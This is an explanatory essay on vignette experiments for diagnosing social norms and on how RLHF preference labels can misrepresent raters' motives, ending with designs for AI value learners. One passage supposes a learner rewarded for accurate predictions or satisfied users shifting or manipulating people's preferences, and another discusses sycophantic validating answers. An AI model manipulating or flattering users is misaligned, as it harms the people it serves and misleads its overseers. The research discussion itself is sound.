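Researchers cannot stage some decisions, such as whether to steal, fight with a partner, marry off a daughter or take in an ageing parent. For acts that are illegal, intimate, rare or high-stakes, the only practical experiment is often a *vignette*, a short story about a character who faces the decision. The researcher varies what the character knows about other people and asks respondents what the character will do. A survey that varies several such details independently is a *factorial survey*.

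The father can more easily imagine a stranger in a village where girls marry late than a change among his own neighbours, and he may also speak more frankly about a stranger than about himself. It would be simpler to ask him what he would do if most families he knows gave up child marriage, but Bicchieri and colleagues expect him to reply that this will never happen, because he knows what his neighbours do and think.

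### Asking direct questions first

To diagnose a practice such as child marriage, Bicchieri and colleagues begin with five direct questions:

1. **Behaviour:** At what age did your daughters marry?
2. **Practical reasons:** What does a father gain and lose if a girl marries early?
3. **Empirical expectation:** Out of 100 married women aged 18 to 25 in your community, how many married before 18?
4. **Personal norm:** Some girls marry before 18. Is this good?
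5. **Normative expectation:** Out of 100 men in your community aged 40 or over, how many think it is good?

Strong practical reasons for marrying daughters early, such as a smaller dowry, suggest self-interest or a custom, and strong personal norms suggest a moral rule. If fathers have neither but expect most other fathers to do the same, the practice is probably a norm, and probably a social norm if they also expect others to approve of it.

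These diagnoses are provisional because a father may have practical reasons, moral convictions and expectations about others at once, and his answers don't show which of them he acts on.

Where child marriage is illegal, fathers may also lie about whether they think it is good. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest having each father toss a coin in secret, say yes if it lands tails and answer truthfully if it lands heads. About half the fathers will get heads, and only they can say no, so the researcher doubles the number of noes to estimate how many fathers think child marriage is wrong. If 100 of 400 fathers say no, the estimate is about 200. The researcher knows that the 100 who said no reject the practice, but can't tell which of the other 300 support it, because any of them may have said yes only because his coin landed tails.

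### Constructing the vignette

1. Choose a character who resembles the respondent in age, sex and income, and who has just moved to a new community. The respondent can then accept facts that would be false in his own town.
2. Write one sentence about how many people there do the act and another about how many approve of it. Vary each between "few" and "most", which gives four versions.
3. Show each respondent one version, chosen at random.
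4. Ask how likely the character is to do the act, and why.
5. Ask separately whether the character should do it, to measure the respondent's personal norm.
6. At the end, ask what the story said about the community, to find out whether respondents noticed.

Step 2 matters because respondents guess whatever the story leaves out. Bicchieri and colleagues describe a Mr Badji, who has received a good marriage offer for his 15-year-old daughter. In one pair of stories, most girls in his village marry before 16 in one version and after finishing school in the other. The second pair varies whether villagers say that a good father first arranges a marriage or an education. A respondent who reads only that most girls marry early may assume that the villagers approve. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019) note in *Nudging with Care* that people often infer approval from common behaviour, but are less ready to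 infer common behaviour from approval.

Some researchers simultaneously vary how many people support a rule and how many follow it. *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19* assigned 196 psychology students to one of three conditions before they judged characters who followed or broke safety rules. In two of the conditions, students read about an invented study of how many New Zealanders supported the rules and how many complied with them. Because both facts changed between these two conditions, any difference in the students' judgements could be due to either.

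*Is Men's Skincare an Emerging Social Norm?* (Rónay, Pelsőci and Bollók, March 2025) measured both expectations in a survey of 217 people, using stories about a third person. Both expectations were fairly high and correlated with each other, which fits an emerging norm. But because the study did not vary the expectations, it could not show that they lead any man to use skincare products.

Researchers can also vary who approves, for example by replacing the villagers with religious leaders or a mother-in-law. If only the mother-in-law's opinion changes the predictions, she belongs to the reference group and the leaders may not. Such tests can correct a researcher's assumptions. Bicchieri and Dimant report that family and close friends influenced sanitation decisions in India but, to the researchers' surprise, neighbours did not.

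### Reading the four versions

Suppose 400 people read about Marta, whose father can no longer live alone. She has a spare room, and the family can afford a good care home nearby. A hundred people read each version. These invented figures show how many predict that she will take him in:

| | Few people think one should | Most people think one should |
|---|---|---|
| Few families take parents in | 30% | 40% |
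| Most families take parents in | 50% | 80% |

The effect of common behaviour is 20 points when few people approve (50 − 30) and 40 points when most do (80 − 40), an average of 30. The effect of approval is 10 points when few families take parents in and 30 points when most do, an average of 20. Together the two facts add 50 points, and the *interaction* is the 20 points by which this exceeds the sum of what each adds alone (20 + 10).

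If respondents predict what they would do themselves, and neither fact makes anyone less willing to take the parent in, the table also shows roughly how many people have conditional preferences. About 30% would take the parent in whatever others did or thought, and 20% would refuse in all four towns. The other 50% have conditional preferences. Common behaviour alone is enough for 20%, and approval alone for 10%. These groups may overlap, so 20% to 30% need only one of the facts. The remaining 20% to 30% need both, as Bicchieri's definition of a social norm requires.

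Interactions are hard to measure precisely. With 100 people per version, the standard error is about 5 points for each of the two average effects and about 9 points for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as the average effects would take four times as many respondents.

Other patterns suggest other kinds of practice:

| Few do it, few approve | Few do it, most approve | Most do it, few approve | Most do it, most approve | Likely interpretation |
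|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Moral rule if most respondents say she should, custom or self-interest if few do |
| 30% | 30% | 80% | 80% | Convention or imitation |
| 30% | 40% | 50% | 80% | Social norm |
| 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% | Response to approval alone |

The predictions are the same for a custom and a moral rule, so the researcher has to tell them apart by the answers about what Marta should do and why. Respondents who describe a custom might say that a spare room is cheaper than a care home, or that families have always done it this way. *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition, not by social policing* describes a real practice in the Chinese village of Dizhengdang that resembles a custom. The researchers did not measure empirical expectations there because every villager knew how people divided the harvest. To test whether the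 villagers' preferences depended on that knowledge, a researcher could set a vignette in a village that divides the harvest differently.

Averages can also hide differences in people's motives. Bicchieri and Dimant give the example of the veil, which many Muslim women wear out of religious conviction and others because they fear severe sanctions. In a mixed group, the averages could look like a weak social norm, even though some of the women would wear the veil whatever others thought.

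### Four decisions in an American survey

*Exploring Poverty's Roots within US Communities* (Bicchieri, Vallier and colleagues, 2024) used this design in a survey of 6,118 Americans, two-thirds of whom had incomes below twice the official poverty line. In each story, a person like the respondent had just moved to a new community. Respondents rated on a four-point scale how likely the person was to drop out of high school, pursue higher education, apply for welfare or respond to disrespect with violence.

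The researchers first compared predictions for the version in which many people did the act and approved of it with predictions for the version in which few did either. If the predictions differed, they tested each expectation by raising it while keeping the other low. They diagnosed a social norm if both expectations affected the predictions, and a descriptive norm, such as a convention, if only the expectation about behaviour did.

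In the full sample, they diagnosed all four decisions as social norms. Others' approval affected predictions about welfare and violence more than how common the behaviour was. In a second story about welfare, respondents predicted that the character would feel less embarrassed when many people claimed it, and especially when many approved. This suggests that stigma deters people from applying.

However, the procedure can miss a social norm because it tests the effect of each expectation only when the other is low. The researchers treat this as equivalent to testing it when the other is high, which is true only if the two expectations do not interact. Among poorer respondents, neither expectation alone significantly changed predictions about violence, but the two together did. This result fits Bicchieri's definition of a social norm well, but the procedure cannot classify it. In Marta's case,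 the procedure would probably miss the 10-point effect of approval, because it is less than twice its standard error of about 7 points.

In a separate set of stories about stealing, respondents thought the character was more likely to steal where many people approved of stealing, but whether many people stole made little difference to their answers. This is another pattern that the procedure has no name for.

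### Vignettes on either side of a legal limit

Researchers can also use vignettes to study what causes a norm. In *Law and Norms*, Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023) ran experiments with 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China to test whether laws change what people consider appropriate. This is hard to test because legislators may ban an act that people already condemn. The researchers therefore compared people's judgments of acts just inside and just outside a legal limit. Selling alcohol to someone a month short of 18 does about as much harm as selling it to someone a month past 18, so without the law, people should judge the two sales almost equally.

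An earlier version of the paper, *Law and Norms* (2021), describes the main British experiments, which had 1,248 participants. Each person rated one version of each of these five stories, mixed with ten unrelated ones. The last column shows how far the average appropriateness rating fell, on the usual scale from −1 to 1:

| Act | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in rating, by sample and method |
|---|---|---|---|
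| An adult has sex with a younger person | Aged 16 years 1 month | Aged 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| A shopkeeper sells alcohol to a youth | Aged 18 years 1 month | Aged 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| A traveller does not declare cash | €100 below the limit | €100 above the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| A woman drives after drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% blood alcohol | 0.38 to 0.61 |
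| A woman drives on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

These are large drops for such small differences in conduct. The drops were generally smaller for the two driving offences, perhaps because respondents thought drivers were more likely to break the limit by accident and the police were less able to measure violations accurately.

The drops were about as large when 334 people guessed the opinions that a separate group had already given, instead of playing a coordination game, where participants might have matched their answers just by calling every illegal act inappropriate. In another experiment with 1,554 people, Lane and colleagues found that arbitrary thresholds with no legal meaning did not produce similar drops.

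The 342 people who gave their own opinions also judged illegal acts more harshly. For undeclared cash, their ratings fell by 0.86 and the guesses about others by 0.97. Laws therefore seem to affect personal norms about as much as they affect beliefs about other people's norms. But the characters had already acted, and nobody predicted what they would do under different expectations. The experiment shows that laws can change norms, but not whether people obey them out of conviction or because of what others think.

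### Whose motives do the predictions reveal?

A respondent's prediction about a character may not match what she would do herself. Bicchieri and colleagues rely on false consensus, arguing that a respondent imagines herself in the character's position, so her prediction reflects her own motives. But she may think that most people follow the crowd and that she doesn't. If everyone thought this way, the predictions would suggest a social norm even though each person acted on principle.

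When a vignette is about a stranger, respondents may answer more honestly because they feel less that the question is about them, but we can be less certain that their answers describe them. A researcher could ask a random half of respondents what they would do themselves and the other half what the stranger would do. If the facts about the community affect the two halves' answers differently, either the predictions don't describe the respondents' own motives or people asked about themselves are presenting themselves in a better light.

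Bicchieri and colleagues also hope to identify people who are less sensitive to norms. This is impossible if each respondent sees only one version of a story, because one prediction doesn't show how that respondent's predictions would change across versions. In Gächter and colleagues' experiment, each participant made a choice for every level of compliance, so the researchers could identify people who always waited at the red light. Showing each respondent every version of a story would give similar information, but respondents might guess what the researcher was testing.

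#### Details that respondents add

Some respondents may imagine that Mr Badji is Muslim and others that he is Hindu. Random assignment stops these differences from favouring one version on average, but they still add noise. The problem is more serious when the fact being varied changes what people imagine. If most families in Marta's town take in their parents, respondents may assume that the care homes are bad. Researchers therefore have to include a good care home in every version of the story, so that Marta's options stay the same.

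Vague quantities cause a similar problem. A respondent may take "many people receive welfare" to mean three in ten, and "many people approve" to mean eight in ten. Approval could then have a larger effect only because she imagined a larger change. The effects would be easier to compare if the vignettes used the same numbers for both facts, such as two in ten in one version and eight in ten in another.

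#### Comparing predictions with behaviour

Respondents lose nothing if they predict wrongly, and predicting that Marta will give up her spare room is much easier than giving up their own. The American survey allows a partial check, because Bicchieri and colleagues also asked respondents about their own behaviour and the people around them.

For welfare, the results from the vignettes differ from those for respondents' own lives. In the vignettes, approval mattered more than how common the behaviour was. In respondents' own lives, each additional person in ten who received welfare was associated with 23% higher odds of having applied, while each additional person who approved was associated with only 3% higher odds. Both figures are adjusted for poverty, age, race, gender and whether respondents lived in a city. For violence, approval had the stronger association in both the vignettes and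 respondents' own lives. However, after the same adjustments, neither approval nor how common violence was had a statistically significant association with respondents' own experience of physical conflict.

The mismatch does not prove that the vignettes are wrong. People whose neighbours receive welfare are more likely to qualify for it themselves, and controlling for poverty may not remove this difference. In addition, the question about higher education asked how many people currently important to the respondent had attended college, but many respondents had made their own decision decades earlier. Someone who went to college may have met many of those people there.

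*Norms and anti-coordination* (Guarnieri and Spadoni, 2024) shows how misleading such associations can be, using an everyday story with real money. British participants in groups of three decided whether to stay home or go out to a favourite place. Staying home paid 20p. Going out paid 40p if one or two people went, but nothing if all three did. Before choosing, 162 people said what they expected most others to do, and another 162 said what they thought was right and what they thought most others considered right.

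Most people thought staying home was right and tended to act accordingly. Opinions about what others considered right were split almost evenly, 82 to 80, and did not predict choices. Most people expected others to stay home, and they tended to do what they expected others to do. This is surprising, because someone who is confident that the others will stay home can double her money by going out. Some may have first decided to stay home and then assumed that others would do the same.

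In a second study, Guarnieri and Spadoni told participants what people in earlier sessions had expected. Participants were less likely to go out after reading that earlier participants expected most people to go out, the opposite of what we would expect if they were imitating others. They were also less likely to go out after reading that earlier participants thought most people considered staying home right. So the expectations people stated before choosing poorly predicted how they responded when researchers told them what others had expected.

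A better test of vignettes would compare predicted choices with real choices made after the same randomly assigned information. Researchers could describe a dictator who receives one of Bicchieri and Xiao's messages and ask respondents how much she will give. They could also show the messages to participants from the same population who actually play the dictator. If the messages changed predicted and actual giving by similar amounts, researchers would have better grounds for using vignettes to study decisions they cannot stage.

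## What preference data for AI training record

Like the experiments above, AI value learning relies on what people choose and how they rate things. But the people who supply the data rarely say what they expected others to do or approve of. When an AI company asks someone to pick the better of two answers, it learns which answer they chose but not their motive.

### Learning from choices and from comparisons

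In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system observes people's behaviour and infers a *reward function*, a rule for scoring outcomes or actions, under which that behaviour makes sense. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) describes an AI trained on how people played an online cooking game, in which a player could help a partner by putting onions on a bridge between their kitchens. In the second of three rounds, a computer-controlled partner either helped the player or looked after its own score. The researchers wanted to know whether people who had received help would give more in the third round. If they do, a system trained only on the third round would attribute the effect of the partner's behaviour to a difference in how altruistic the players are.

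*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses people's judgements of a model's answers instead. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes four steps:

1. Raters, also called annotators, compare or rank several answers to the same prompt.
2. If several people rated the same answers, the developers combine their labels, for example by majority vote.
3. The developers train a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score, to predict the labels.
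4. They adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but train on the same kind of labels.

The usual reward model assumes that raters choose according to a conditional logit, the model Krupka and Weber used. Here there are only two options, and each answer has a single score instead of separate terms for money and norms. If 70% of raters choose answer A over answer B, A's score is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, higher than B's. The score combines everything that influenced the raters, so it will be the same whether they liked A themselves or chose it because they thought most people would.

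### What raters may mean by "better"

Suppose a user writes that her father can no longer live alone, and asks whether she has to take him in. Answer A reassures her that she doesn't. Answer B says that grown children owe their parents care. Answer C sets out the arguments on both sides, and answer D gives no opinion but suggests a social worker. A rater has to pick the best answer, and her label depends on how she reads the question:

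| How she reads the question | What she reports | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer do I like best? | She would enjoy getting a reassuring reply | A |
| Which answer is right? | She believes that children should look after their parents | B |
| Which answer would most people choose? | She expects most people to want both sides | C |
| Which answer does the company want? | She guesses that the company avoids personal advice | D |

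Her values are the same in all four rows. A hundred raters with exactly her views could split evenly among the answers, and the developers would think they had found a deep moral disagreement. The developers could also miss a real disagreement, because raters with very different values might give almost the same labels if they all guessed what most people would choose.

Coyne argues that how to interpret the labels depends on why the developers want them. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or decide with some authority as representatives of the public. Each purpose calls for a different question. A developer might ask raters which answer best fits company policy, whether most people would find an answer offensive, or whether the system should be able to produce it.

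Actual instructions are often less clear. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. But some of their instructions only told raters to make sure the outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a rater who reads this can't tell whose standard to apply. Researchers at Anthropic mostly let their raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Both projects called the results preferences, even though OpenAI was trying to record its researchers' standards and Anthropic was trying to record its raters' standards.

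Other projects tell raters more plainly which reading to use. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected a dataset called Community Alignment from 3,603 people in five countries and asked them to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company or others might value. If people follow this instruction, it excludes the last two readings in the table, but "own opinion" still covers both what a rater likes and what she thinks is right.

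*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares Community Alignment with two other datasets, one in which crowdworkers played the role of users and one in which real users voted on answers to their own questions. Raters in those two datasets often favoured answers that validated the user. Raters in Community Alignment often marked such answers down, and overall they showed almost no preference for or against them. The instruction to ignore others may have contributed to this difference, and the different people and prompts may have too.

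OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to rank four answers to each prompt twice, first by their own preferences and then by what would be best for the world. The resulting dataset, CoVal, contains 18,384 pairs of rankings, according to its page on Hugging Face. One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. Of the 14 people who ranked the answers to it, six changed their ranking the second time. Four of the six only added or removed ties, and just one replaced a clear favourite with another.

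A single prompt can't show how common such differences are. People always gave their own preference first, which may have made their second ranking more similar to it. A judgment about what is best for the world is closer to a personal norm than to an expectation about others, and people didn't have to predict what others would choose for either ranking.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares people's own rankings with those of a model that applied the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Where they agree, a label can't show whether a rater gave her own preference or guessed the company's policy. Experiments on norms have the same problem: when a person's ratings of the personal and social norms match, her choices can't show how much weight she gives each. Disagreements were concentrated in political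 content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, so these topics would be the most useful for finding out which standard raters apply.

### Labels without a stable preference

All four readings assume that the rater has something to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that often she does not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers *non-attitudes*. They distinguish these from preferences that people construct on the spot, errors caused by the rating task, and genuine preferences. To tell them apart, they propose four checks on whether a rater is consistent:

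| Check | What the researcher does | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeats the same item later | A non-attitude |
| Framing | Asks the same thing in different words | A preference constructed on the spot |
| Order | Swaps the order of the answers | Careless rating |
| Related items | Asks about the same value in several ways | No coherent position, or one still forming |

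They applied the first check to PRISM, a dataset in which people score models' answers on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items, each pair scored by one person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs. In 44 of these, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These numbers depend on their view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and they assumed nobody could have one about greetings. The person who scored the greeting may instead have been comparing it with different answers each time.

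The researchers used PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, for the framing check. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. For pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Inconsistency also affected the overall results. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

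This is strong evidence that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are closer to people's real values. Someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will look very consistent, so the filter could favour people who see harm in almost every prompt over people who draw finer distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward models that developers train on the labels.

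The checks can separate consistent answers from arbitrary ones, but they can't identify the motive behind a consistent answer. A rater who always guesses what the company wants and a rater who always reports her own taste may each repeat their labels a month later, or when the wording or order changes. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that consistency checks miss a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when others take it to mean "supportive". Guesses about company policy may even be more consistent than personal tastes, in which case filtering out inconsistent answers would leave a larger share of guesses in the data. To separate these motives, a researcher would have to change what raters believe about the company or other people, which none of the four checks does.

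Disagreement between raters is just as hard to interpret. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same answers, and found diverging preferences in 39% of comparisons in one and 24% in the other. They attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous prompts and differences in taste, such as how long an answer should be, rather than to mistakes. But they inferred these causes from reading the examples. A rater who picks the shorter answer may like short answers or think that users do.

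### Instructions, displays and beliefs about the system

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) showed that raters labelled the same objects differently when asked for a factual description than when asked whether the object broke a rule based on that fact. For example, someone might agree that a comment is rude but not that it violates a ban on rude comments. A developer who trains a model on the factual labels and then uses it to detect violations therefore builds in an error. Coyne's proposal to split rating tasks into separate dimensions and choose instructions for each would address both this problem and the confusion over whose standard to apply.

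In more recent experiments, labels changed even when people judged the same behaviour against the same goal. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. One clip can be better than another because the vehicle earns more points in it, or because the vehicle makes better decisions that will earn it more points after the clip ends.

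The researchers tried to make people judge by one standard or the other. Showing people the relevant totals and training them both worked well. Changing only the wording of the question had some effect, but it was significant only for certain standards and settings. The vehicle's points were worth the same throughout, so the changes in people's labels don't reflect a change in their goals. A learner that assumes the wrong standard would infer the wrong reward function even from honest answers.

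Raters' preferences also depend on their beliefs about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who trusts the car's driving may prefer the short road, while one who doubts it may prefer the long road, even though both want to arrive quickly and safely.

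To test this, they randomly assigned people to watch a self-driving car drive well, watch it drift across lanes and crash, or watch no video. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, always within the law. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered only 46 people per group. The researchers had dropped over 40% of participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and had also excluded all answers given with less than extreme confidence.

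The crash video may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. But people who had seen the car crash were more critical of its abilities when the researchers asked what skills it needed to learn. If their labels reflected lower trust in this car, a learner that treated those labels as direct evidence of their preferences would wrongly infer that they care less about speed.

### When people know that they are training an AI

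Inverse reinforcement learning can also have these problems, even though it uses what people do and not what they say. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) found that people act differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. Participants played the ultimatum game, deciding whether to accept other players' offers, and some learned that an AI would train on their decisions. According to WashU, the researchers' university, they ran five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. Participants who thought they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even though this cost them money. They kept doing this after learning that the training had stopped.

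Whether these choices are misleading depends on what the system is supposed to learn. They exaggerate how much people will sacrifice for fairness in ordinary life, but they may be good evidence of how people want an AI to behave.

People who expect to play against an AI later may also have a selfish reason to teach it fairness. Treiman, Ho and Kool therefore tested whether people change their play when the training brings them no benefit, in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. They later ran three experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), on whether people make these changes intuitively, because of social norms, or deliberately, for personal gain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite this research as evidence that raters sometimes override their own judgement to give a system the norms they want it to have.

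Raters can also misreport their preferences to influence a model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites earlier work showing that standard RLHF in effect combines labels by a *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives an answer a point each time a rater ranks it above another. Suppose a rater prefers answer A to B and B to C, and thinks B is A's only serious rival. She can help A by ranking B last, but the system then wrongly learns that she prefers C to B.

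### When developers reward agreement

Developers often try to detect careless raters by checking whether each rater's labels agree with other people's. If raters know that their pay or future work depends on agreement, the task becomes a coordination game, in which raters do best by giving the answer they expect from others.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, but all of them expect only 30% of the others to choose A. Without a bonus for agreement, they answer honestly, and the reward model scores A higher than B by ln(60/40), or 0.41. If a bonus for agreement leads 50 of the 60 to switch, only 10 raters choose A, and the model scores A lower than B by ln(90/10), or 2.20. The developer then trains the system to give B, even though most of the raters prefer A.

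The usual quality measure, agreement between raters, would not reveal this. Two raters picked at random would agree about 52% of the time before the bonus and 82% after it, so the data would seem to have improved.

A rater who has to match the developer's answers has a similar reason to guess what the developer thinks. According to Coyne, the InstructGPT team looked for raters who agreed with the researchers, using 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. This fit the team's aim of extending its own preferences, but it would be a poor way to learn what the public wants.

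Many developers also use *golden questions*, which have known answers, to check raters' work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyses how to motivate raters with them, using a model in which labels become noisier as raters become less committed to the task. This model makes sense when an answer contains a factual error that any careful reader would find. But when the question is whether a daughter should take in her father, a committed rater may sincerely reject the answer that the developer considers correct. Coyne therefore accepts agreement checks for questions of fact and for raters who stand in for the designers, but advises against them for measuring a population's preferences.

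Filtering ratings after they are collected can hide disagreement, though it can't change the answers of raters who don't know about it. Zhang and colleagues note that the original release of HelpSteer2, one of their two datasets, left out items on which raters disagreed strongly. They also found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as decisively when raters' preferences diverged as when raters agreed.

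It is uncertain how strongly agreement-based rewards distort labels in practice. In the coordination-game experiments, paying people to match others changed their ratings little, but most of those experiments used questions where people's own views already fit the norm. A rater who could lose her job for disagreeing also has more at stake than one who could miss a small bonus.

Some payment rules reward agreement less directly. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It pays more for answers that are more common than people predicted. In the example above, A would earn more if raters answered honestly, because 60% prefer it and they expected only 30% to choose it. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses this rule to train language models, not to pay human raters,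 and notes that answering honestly is not always the best strategy in groups as small as three. The rule can't be used on existing comparison data that contain only people's choices, because it also needs their predictions.

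## Designs that an AI value learner could adapt

In the invented company described earlier, only 20 of 100 employees think people should answer work emails in the evening, but on average they guess that 75 do. Suppose most of them answer for that reason, and an AI assistant that learns from their behaviour starts drafting replies at nine at night. It has correctly inferred what they do, but not what they would like to do. To avoid this mistake, its developers would have to add something to the record of choices, and each design asks for something different:

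| Design | What the learner needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Paired questions about one's own view and others' views | Permission to ask | Two or three more answers per item |
| Vignettes | Permission to ask, and random assignment of versions | Reading time, for answers with nothing at stake |
| Information treatments | Control over what people read before they choose | Changes in what people believe about each other |
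| Private choices and exits | A setting nobody can observe, or a way to decline | Less data about individuals |
| Natural changes in visibility or custom | Records from before and after the change | Waiting, and weaker evidence about causes |

### Questions and stories

Paired questions cost the least to add. AI companies already ask raters which of two answers is better. A company could ask each rater which answer she herself prefers, and then how many of 100 other raters she thinks prefer it. The other raters' own answers show how accurate her guess is, so the company can pay her for accuracy without collecting more data. In the earlier example, where raters underestimated support for answer A, these questions would have revealed the mistake before a bonus for agreement could hide it.

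The company could ask about only a random tenth of the items to find which topics produce a gap between people's own views and their guesses about others. It could then concentrate on those topics, since it can estimate separate weights for the two motives only where views and guesses differ.

However, the answers show what a person believes about others, not whether that belief affects what she does. An employee may know that her colleagues expect evening replies but answer at night only because she leaves work at four to pick up her children.

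Vignettes come closer to testing whether expectations affect behavior, because the researcher varies what the character expects of others. They also suit AI developers, since a language model can write four versions of a story for thousands of situations at little cost. But a model asked to describe an office where few people answer evening emails may also make the office sound relaxed. It is safer to generate one story and change only the two sentences about what others do and approve of.

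Adding more stories does not make the answers less hypothetical. For a few decisions, developers could compare the answers with real choices made under both sets of expectations. If respondents predict a fall of 40 percentage points but the real fall is 20, developers should at least distrust the size of the other predicted effects.

### Private settings

A value learner has difficulty observing a private choice, because people who know it is recording them have an audience, as they did in Treiman, Ho and Kool's experiments. Before sending an answer, a user's phone could apply the coin toss that Bicchieri and colleagues suggest, which would partly protect the user's privacy. This would help a system that learns about a population, but not an assistant that has to learn about one user.

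Exits are easier to provide. An app that asks for donations could give a random subset of users a button that stops the requests, then compare their donations with those of other users. As with other exits, a norm would apply to pressing the button itself.

### Changing expectations responsibly

Information treatments provide the best evidence about whether expectations affect choices. An AI assistant can also run them easily, perhaps without anyone noticing. For example, telling a user "Most people in your team reply the same evening" is an information treatment, even if the developer thinks of it as a helpful tip.

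Unlike participants in a laboratory experiment, a user who wants help with an email has not agreed to let an AI developer vary what she believes about her colleagues. Telling her the exact purpose in advance could spoil the experiment, but the developer can ask for general consent to studies in which information varies. Users should be able to refuse without losing the service, and the developer should explain afterwards what it varied and why.

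A truthful message must be accurate and must not mislead. Someone who reads a true account of one session in which participants acted selfishly may end up with a less accurate picture of other people than she had before. A laboratory participant acts on that picture for a few minutes among strangers, but an assistant's user may act on it for months among colleagues.

The company can avoid this problem by telling everyone that only 20 of 100 employees support evening replies, but choosing at random who hears this month and who hears next month. This gives it a proper comparison group during the first month, and everyone ends up better informed. However, this design can only move beliefs towards the truth, so it cannot show what people would do if a norm that really exists disappeared.

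The effects may also last, as those of training an AI did in Treiman, Ho and Kool's experiments. A message that lowers expectations could even come true because people believe it. Suppose everyone in a population normally shares 80% of the time, but half of them share only 30% of the time when they expect little sharing from others. If everyone reads that few people share, overall sharing falls to 55%. People outside the study then see less sharing and may lower their own expectations. An experiment with 50 strangers is unlikely to do this, but a system with millions of users could. Treatments that lower expectations should therefore stay small and avoid groups whose members deal with one another.

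A learner that chooses the messages itself, and is rewarded for accurate predictions or satisfied users, could also score well by making people more predictable or easier to satisfy. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) warn in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a system which optimises for people's current preferences may shift or manipulate them, and that it is hard to say which changes are legitimate. People should therefore approve the messages in advance, and the learner's reward should not depend on how anyone responds to them.

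### Waiting for a change

A change in visibility or custom can sometimes serve as a natural experiment. Suppose some of a company's offices stop displaying when each employee last replied to an email. In those offices, the share of employees who reply in the evening falls from 80% to 60%, while in the other offices it falls from 80% to 75%. The difference between the two drops, 15 percentage points, is an estimate of how much evening work depended on being visible.

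This estimate assumes that the two groups of offices would otherwise have changed in the same way. That might be false if some offices hid reply times because employees were already complaining about evening work. A change in custom can be even harder to interpret. If a new manager stops writing after six, employees may expect less of each other, but they also have fewer emails to answer.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what a system can infer from watching someone who is still learning what suits her. If the system can assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best for her, but they proved that no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she values every alternative. Under the stronger assumption that her choices follow a conditional logit and her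 own estimates of each action's value become accurate, the system can recover these values in the limit.

Their proofs assume that a person's underlying preferences stay fixed, but a change in expectations may also change what she prefers to do. The proofs are still a reason for caution about the first weeks after such a change. An observer may learn fairly soon that an employee has settled on replying in the morning, but not how much inconvenience would make her go back to evenings.

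### Updating on three acts of sharing

A small calculation shows why developers might use these designs. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about a woman who often shares money. She may share regardless of what she expects others to do, or her sharing may depend on those expectations. Both hypotheses predict that she will share with probability 0.8 under normal conditions, so if the learner starts with even odds, they stay even no matter how many of her choices it observes under those conditions.

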